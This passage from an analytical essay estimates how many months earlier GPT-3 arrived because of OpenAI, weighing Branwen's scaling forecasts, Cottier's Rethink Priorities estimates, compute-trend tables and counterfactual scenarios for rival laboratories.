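This list doesn't show that GPT-3 was inevitable, even though many companies built something similar within two years, because those companies could learn from GPT-3 that such a model was possible. Norbert Wiener made a similar point about the atomic bomb in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in a passage that *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes. He compared science to breaking a code, where the most valuable thing to know is that the message isn't gibberish. Likewise, the most important secret about the bomb was that someone could build one, and the United States gave that away by using it. Wiener expected other countries to need only a few more years to build their own.

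The earlier condition for a worthwhile bet, p × V > C, shows how this works. Suppose a successful model is worth five times what it costs. A laboratory that puts the chance of success at 10% expects to get back half its money, so it doesn't try. Then OpenAI publishes GPT-3, and the laboratory raises its estimate to 90%. It now expects four and a half times its money and begins at once. Another laboratory that had put the chance at 30% all along would have expected one and a half times its money and might have gone ahead without GPT-3. After May 2020 both laboratories train a large model, and an outsider can't tell which of them would have done so anyway.

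Other companies imitated GPT-3 quickly, which shows that they had the computers and engineers or could soon get them. It is very weak evidence of whether they would have taken the risk first. Only work that began before the GPT-3 paper can help answer that question, so Irving's brief account of Gopher is more useful here than the whole table of followers.

Wiener's comparison isn't perfect. OpenAI revealed much more to its rivals than the fact that GPT-3 was possible, because the paper described the model's size, design and training text. The Soviet Union also had more than the news from Hiroshima to work from before it tested its first bomb in 1949, because its spies had obtained American designs. And even before GPT-3, rivals had much better evidence about scaling than in 2018. Anyone could read the GPT-2 results and the scaling laws, so a rival's estimate of p may have been rising anyway.

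In the follow-up essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, Branwen recalled that many researchers first dismissed GPT-3 as an expensive way to get moderate gains on benchmarks. Their opinion changed over the following half-year, as people tried the model and shared what it wrote. If OpenAI had published the paper but kept the model private, as Google did with Meena, other laboratories might have been slower to imitate it.

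### Branwen's forecast

Branwen's 2020 essay makes the strongest case that GPT-3 depended on OpenAI's beliefs, and it makes predictions that people can now check. If other laboratories had failed to build a GPT-3 because they stubbornly disbelieved in scaling, most of them should have carried on as before even after GPT-3 appeared.

Branwen expected roughly this. *The Scaling Hypothesis* called it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies, let alone start an arms race. Branwen doubted that DeepMind or Google Brain was already working on something comparable. The essay proposed watching whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects", including Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, Google and Facebook, would start training very large models.

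The forecast did badly. DeepMind was training Gopher within weeks of Branwen's October 2020 check for rivals to GPT-3. Huawei, Naver and AI21 Labs, none of them on the list of likely rivals, announced larger models within 15 months of GPT-3. By May 2022 Branwen acknowledged that several organisations had built their own GPT-3s and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scale. A note added to the original essay in 2025 answers "Roughly, yes" to its question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

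However, these predictions were about how laboratories would react to GPT-3, and a laboratory that changed its mind afterwards may have lacked conviction before. Apart from DeepMind's early work, nothing that happened later contradicts Branwen's claim that OpenAI's rivals weren't about to build such a model in the spring of 2020. The 2022 essay still described scaling as a minority view that most deep learning researchers ignored or disliked.

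The followers' caution about size also fits this. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Over the next two years, the largest dense model grew only threefold, to PaLM's 540 billion parameters, and the most compute used to train a model grew about eightfold. A comparable leap beyond GPT-3 would have been far more expensive, so the slower growth wasn't purely a matter of belief. But OpenAI also made the next big jump, with GPT-4 in March 2023. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training it took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 64 times GPT-3's compute and eight times PaLM's.

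Branwen's later notes suggest that even GPT-3 had a limited effect on large companies. In 2022 Branwen predicted that these companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. Branwen later called this the essay's most important mistake, because ChatGPT's popularity panicked them into competing. On this account, OpenAI had to surprise its rivals once before they trained such models and again before they sold them.

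The weakest part of Branwen's argument is the claim that OpenAI's rivals were too set in their views to change. They responded to evidence within months, or at most two years. If a 175-billion-parameter model could change their minds, a series of smaller ones might have too, though more slowly. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google were already producing such a series before May 2020, and each new model gave the next laboratory slightly more reason to try a larger one.

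## How many months earlier did GPT-3 arrive because of OpenAI?

If OpenAI's rivals had kept enlarging their models step by step, they would probably have built something like GPT-3 eventually. In late 2022, Ben Cottier made the most detailed attempt to work out when they would have done so, in a series for the research organisation Rethink Priorities on how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to others. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises the series.

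Cottier estimated that GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected, and that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the work of Google and DeepMind by about six months. Neither is an estimate of how much later such a model would have arrived without OpenAI.

### Eleven months ahead of expectations

Cottier used three methods to estimate when an informed person in the spring of 2020 would have expected a model with as much training compute as GPT-3, and averaged the results.

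He began with trend lines from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of the compute used to train AI models. A trend line assumes that compute grows by a constant factor g each year. Starting from a level C₀, the number of years until somebody uses C is

t = ln(C / C₀) / ln(g)

Cottier extended five such lines by eye, using only models from before GPT-3, and gave each a weight.

| Trend line | Growth per year | Reaches GPT-3's compute | Weight |
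|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep learning era | 6.3-fold | 17 months after GPT-3 | 40% |
| Language models, since about 2015 | 12.6-fold | 9 months after | 20% |
| All AI models, whole deep learning era | – | 33 months after | 20% |
| All AI models, since about 2015 | 2.5-fold | 75 months after | 10% |
| Unusually large models only | 2-fold | 22 months after | 10% |

The weighted average is 25 months, which gives June 2022. The 75-month line contributes 7.5 of those months despite its low weight. Cottier left it out as an outlier when calculating the spread of the five results, but kept it in the average. Without it, the average falls to 19 months.

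Because some models always use far more compute than the average, Cottier also looked at how far above the language trend the biggest models tended to be. They were commonly ten times above it, and Google's chatbot Meena was about 11 times above it. On this basis, people should have expected a model with GPT-3's compute when the average reached a tenth of that amount, in late July 2020, only two months after OpenAI's paper.

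The tenfold allowance cuts the estimate of how early GPT-3 arrived from 17 months to 2, because the language trend takes 15 months to grow tenfold. A Google translation model from 2014 was 18 times above the trend. An 18-fold allowance moves the expected date to March 2020, which would make GPT-3 two months late.

Cottier's third method used a remark by a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories toward such models about a year earlier than they would have gone otherwise, though it was hard to be sure. Cottier counted this as 12 months, which gave May 2021 as the estimated date for GPT-3's arrival without OpenAI.

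He gave the average trend a weight of 30%, the trend adjusted for the largest models 50%, and the remark 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

That gives an expected date of April 2021. Cottier considered the adjusted trend less rigorous than the average but closer to what he wanted to know. That is a sensible reason to favour it, but the result still depends heavily on the weights.

| Change to the calculation | Months ahead of expectations |
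|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Equal weights for the three methods | 13 |
| Leave out the average trend | 5 |
| Leave out the trend adjusted for the largest models | 20 |
| Leave out the researcher's remark | 11 |
| Leave out only the 75-month line | 9 |

Cottier's 90% interval for the overall figure, 5 to 17 months, is too narrow. The two trend methods use the same data, yet their 90% intervals don't overlap. One runs from August 2021 to April 2023 and the other from December 2019 to May 2021. Cottier also set the limits for the trend results at one standard deviation, or about ten months, either side. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that covers only about 68% of cases, and covering 90% would take about 16 months either side. That correction alone widens the overall interval to roughly 1 to 21 months.

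The calculation also assumes that the three methods' errors are independent, which Cottier acknowledged was wrong. If the methods all erred together, the corrected interval would run from six months late to 27 months early.

Cottier gives the interval as October 2020 to October 2022, but 17 months after May 2020 is October 2021. The year 2022 is probably a typing error, because the 17-month figure agrees with the rest of the calculation.

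### Other trend lines, other answers

Cottier's lines are only a few of those someone could reasonably have drawn in 2020. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, measured growth in training compute before GPT-3 at 3.2-fold a year for notable models in general and 6.9-fold for models among the ten largest at release. The table below applies both rates to four earlier models, using compute figures from Epoch AI's database. GNMT was a Google translation system, and AlphaStar was DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft.

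| Starting model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-3's compute at 3.2-fold growth | GPT-3's compute at 6.9-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | January 2020 | September 2018 |
| T5, October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² | September 2021 | December 2020 |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | September 2020 | May 2020 |
| Meena, January 2020 | 1.1 × 10²³ | December 2020 | August 2020 |

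Depending on the trend line, GPT-3 arrived between 20 months late and 16 months early. In the most instructive row, AlphaStar, it arrived exactly on time at the faster growth rate. DeepMind had already used as much compute on that video-game system as Google used on Meena. GPT-3's compute was therefore extraordinary for text, where models had started from a much lower level, but not for AI research as a whole. Epoch AI found that the compute used for the largest language models grew about tenfold a year after 2017, then slowed to about fivefold around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the rest of AI.

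An older trend makes GPT-3 look very late. In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, doubling about every 3.4 months. By OpenAI's estimates, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so on this trend somebody should have trained it in early 2018.

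Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. To stay on the trend, a laboratory in 2021 would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post, described GPT-3 as a sign that the trend had held, because it reached the predicted range of thousands of petaflop/s-days in 2020. But AlphaGo Zero was already in that range in 2017, at 1,860 petaflop/s-days.

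That trend depended heavily on two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than anything before them. Epoch AI left both out of its preferred analysis because most of their compute went into simulating games, and including them distorted the trend. Epoch's current database puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 250 times less than OpenAI's estimate, perhaps because it no longer counts the simulated games. Cottier's line for unusually large models, one of five, came from data that included these programs at their older, much higher estimates.

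Even ordinary entries are uncertain. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-1 is about a fifth of the one OpenAI published. One wrong entry barely changes a trend line fitted to dozens of models, but it can greatly change an extrapolation from a single model, as in the table above.

We can't use newer growth rates to determine what people should have expected in 2020, because they include models built by companies that already knew about GPT-3. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 for AI models in general, and about fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models.

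### Why surprise is different from delay

How far ahead of the trend a model arrives can differ from how much one laboratory sped up its arrival. If two laboratories secretly trained a GPT-3 and finished a week apart, both 11 months ahead of the trend, the model would arrive 11 months earlier than everyone expected, but without the first laboratory it would have arrived only a week later. If instead everyone knew that one laboratory was building such a model and that nobody else wanted to, its arrival would surprise no one, but without that laboratory it could have arrived years later.

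How surprising GPT-3 was also depends on whose expectations count. Danny Hernandez, who worked on OpenAI's compute trend and later joined Anthropic, said on a podcast that new models from GPT-3 onward had been close to what he expected (Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023)). He said people who had not followed the exponential trends were mostly surprised and disoriented. He was speaking three years after GPT-3 and knew OpenAI's research from the inside, so his expectations are a poor guide to Google's. GPT-3 was hardly early by his standard, but that wouldn't make OpenAI any easier to replace.

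Another problem is that OpenAI helped to create the trend. The language models from before May 2020 include GPT-1, GPT-2, and Nvidia's and Microsoft's enlarged versions of GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 only eight months after GPT-1, but GPT-2 used about a hundred times as much compute, according to Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* also calls Meena "GPT-inspired", but this is probably an overstatement, because Meena grew out of Google's own chatbots.

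A trend in model size is a fair starting point for estimating when GPT-3 would have arrived if OpenAI had stopped after GPT-2, because GPT-1, GPT-2 and the models they inspired would still exist. If OpenAI had never worked on language, those models wouldn't exist, and the trend would show how fast the field moved with OpenAI's help. Removing GPT-1 and GPT-2 from the data doesn't correct for this, because nobody can tell how large Nvidia's or Microsoft's models would have been without them.

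### Six months for Google and DeepMind

Cottier's other estimate is more relevant to the question. His best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up both Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

He started from the 11 months of surprise and adjusted that figure using what people in the field had told him. The anonymous researcher's "about a year" supported a large effect, as did Geoffrey Irving's statement that GPT-3 gave DeepMind's existing project an organisational push. The views of Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with models such as BERT, supported a smaller effect. She found GPT-3 impressive engineering but not surprising, and thought somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale. She couldn't say when, because Google had the resources but might not have made it a priority.

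Cottier lowered the figure partly because of Turc's view and partly because he thought a compute trend did not fully reflect developers' growing interest in language models since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about Google's or DeepMind's plans in 2020. The six-month estimate is therefore a personal judgement with a wide margin, and both it and the 11-month estimate draw on the researcher's remark.

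The timing is consistent with such a push but doesn't establish what caused it. OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper in a way meant to avoid hype and published it without the usual blog post. Toby Shevlane, a researcher who studied how AI models spread, found that Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their eventual peak until 11 July 2020. They peaked in the week of 19 July, as early users posted demonstrations of the model writing software. DeepMind began training Gopher about four months later, in November. Cottier could not tell whether his six months came from inside knowledge, the paper or this wave of publicity.

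He also used the same figure for a different claim, that another developer would have matched GPT-3 within about six months if OpenAI had not published its papers. Counting from May 2020, that means by about November 2020. But the first known rival model of that scale, Gopher, was finished in December 2020, by a team that knew about GPT-3. Taken literally, the claim means that rivals would have moved slightly faster without GPT-3's example than they did with it.

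The figure is easier to understand when added to the date DeepMind finished Gopher, December 2020. If GPT-3 brought Gopher forward by six months, DeepMind would otherwise have finished a similar model in about June 2021. The interval of 1 to 18 months gives a range of January 2021 to June 2022.

### When did OpenAI finish training GPT-3?

OpenAI and DeepMind both held back their papers, so it is fairer to compare them by when they finished training their models. That date is known for Gopher, but OpenAI has not published it for GPT-3. Cottier guessed, with low confidence, that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before its paper came out. He assumed that OpenAI spent about three months testing the model and writing the paper, then delayed publication by another four.

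Good evidence suggests that OpenAI delayed publishing GPT-3. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the model "existed for a long time before the paper came out", and described the delay as a matter of months. The employee also recalled that waiting was stressful because another laboratory might have published first.

But October 2019 seems early for training to have ended. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster from Microsoft, which had agreed to its $1 billion investment only in July. Finishing by October would have left three months to set up the machines and complete by far the largest language-model run yet, unless much of that work began before the agreement. If training ended in January 2020, OpenAI could still have spent three months writing the paper and then waited, though only about a month, to publish it.

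Using Cottier's date, Gopher came 14 months after GPT-3. This gap is not a minimum for how much longer the world would have waited without GPT-3, for several reasons:

- GPT-3 may have been finished later than Cottier guessed.
- Another company may have trained a comparable model and never announced it.
- GPT-3 may have led a rival to drop a similar plan, or to start again with something larger or more original.

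Cottier considered a version of the last possibility, in which a rival held back a nearly finished model to avoid looking like an imitator. He thought this less than 50% likely, because such a rival would probably have improved its model and published within six months, and nobody did. But DeepMind kept quiet about Gopher for a year, so the lack of a publication in those six months is weaker evidence against a hidden rival.

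OpenAI could also have brought GPT-3 forward by more than 14 months. Gopher might have come later or been smaller if DeepMind's researchers had not had GPT-3's example and the organisational push that came with it.

### If OpenAI had stopped after GPT-2

Cottier's figures bear only on this case, in which just GPT-3 and the scaling laws are missing.

The delay can be measured between finishing dates or between publication dates. Adding Cottier's six months to Gopher's finishing date gives June 2021, which is 20 months after GPT-3 was finished if his guess for GPT-3's date is right, or 17 months if OpenAI finished in January 2020. The first rival model published that met his definition was Naver's HyperCLOVA, announced in May 2021. If GPT-3 sped Naver up by six months too, HyperCLOVA would otherwise have been announced in November 2021, 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier's six-month guess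 didn't cover Naver, and it may be too low for HyperCLOVA, a Korean model that was more obviously a response to GPT-3 than Gopher was.

A rough check from model sizes gives a shorter delay. The largest dense language model grew from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to Turing-NLG's 17 billion in February 2020, about elevenfold in a year. Another year at that pace gives

17 billion × 11.3 ≈ 190 billion parameters

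in February 2021, nine months after the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI built none of the models that carried the record from 1.5 to 17 billion. But each of those increases was cheap compared with the next one, and Turing-NLG used only about 5% of GPT-3's compute. Keeping up the pace would have required some company to spend roughly twenty times as much within a year.

Building the model need not have taken long. OPT, Meta's copy of GPT-3, took 78 days from the start of the project to the trained model, including 33 days of training. Meta had OpenAI's paper to follow and Nvidia's software to build on, so a laboratory in 2020 would have been slower, but perhaps by months rather than years. Most of the delay would have come from waiting for somebody to decide to spend the money. Cottier similarly concluded that OpenAI's willingness to pay for the compute probably mattered most in the real history.

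The delay also depends on what counts as a GPT-3-like model. In *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, Cottier set the minimum training compute at 10²³ FLOP. Google had narrowly passed that by December 2019 with Meena, which used 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP. But Cottier didn't count Meena as GPT-3-like. His definition also requires enough training data to roughly follow the scaling laws, and Meena was a small model trained on the same conversations 164 times. Google could have reached the required compute without any delay and still taken a year or more to use it on a general model.

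These comparisons suggest a delay of about nine to 20 months, and a year to a year and a half seems the most reasonable guess. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all rely on the same few models. Microsoft could also have moved faster than any of them imply, since in this alternative history it would have had a large cluster, its own 17-billion-parameter model and a partner that no longer wanted to scale up.

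### If OpenAI had stayed with games and robots

In this scenario, OpenAI never builds GPT-1 or GPT-2 either, and its believers in scale stay at the company but work on something else. No published estimate covers this case, but the delay should be longer than if OpenAI had stopped after GPT-2.

Without OpenAI, other researchers would also have had to produce substitutes for GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 looks easy to replace, since Google was close behind. GPT-2 would have been harder, because Google had not tested what its own large left-to-right model could do besides predict text. Neither Nvidia nor Microsoft would have had a general-purpose text model to enlarge until someone ran such tests and published encouraging results.

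The delays at each step would not necessarily add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that without OpenAI's example each of these steps takes longer:

- GPT-1: four months
- GPT-2: 12 months
- GPT-3: 12 months

The total delay is 28 months if each step has to wait for the one before, but it could be as little as 12 if laboratories would have pursued all three in parallel. The figure depends on how much Google's later work relied on OpenAI's, and the record supports some reliance for BERT but much less for T5 or Meena. Google's spending on text would probably have kept rising, perhaps more slowly, so by 2021 Google might have had a gap-filling or translation model trained with as much compute as GPT-3, while nobody had a model like GPT-3.

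DeepMind's path would also have been less certain, because Irving might have arrived from OpenAI with less reason to expect language models to be good enough for his safety research soon.

### If nobody had founded OpenAI

The delay is hardest to estimate in this case because OpenAI's staff would have been free to work elsewhere. GPT-1 and GPT-2 might again not have existed, at least in their familiar form, which would have lengthened the delay. But Sutskever, Amodei and Radford could have spent those years at companies with more computers than OpenAI had, which might have shortened it.

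If they had persuaded Google to spend Meena's compute on a general text model, and the results had been good, a model like GPT-3 could have followed within months. The delay would then have been small, and the model could even have arrived before GPT-3 did if Google's leaders had been convinced a year earlier. If the same people had scattered among several laboratories, or had failed to get the chips, the delay could have been as long as if OpenAI had kept working on games.

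Nobody appears to have published a careful estimate for this case either. One commenter in an online discussion guessed that something like ChatGPT would have come three to seven years later if OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-2 and trained its models on human feedback. The commenter called this eyeballing and was not very confident in it. ChatGPT also needed more than scale, so the guess can't be compared directly with Cottier's figures.

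*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* describes a still larger change, a world without OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic in which companies buy chips and build data centres for AI years later than they did. It is fiction rather than a forecast, and it removes DeepMind, one of the laboratories most likely to have built a GPT-3 in OpenAI's place.
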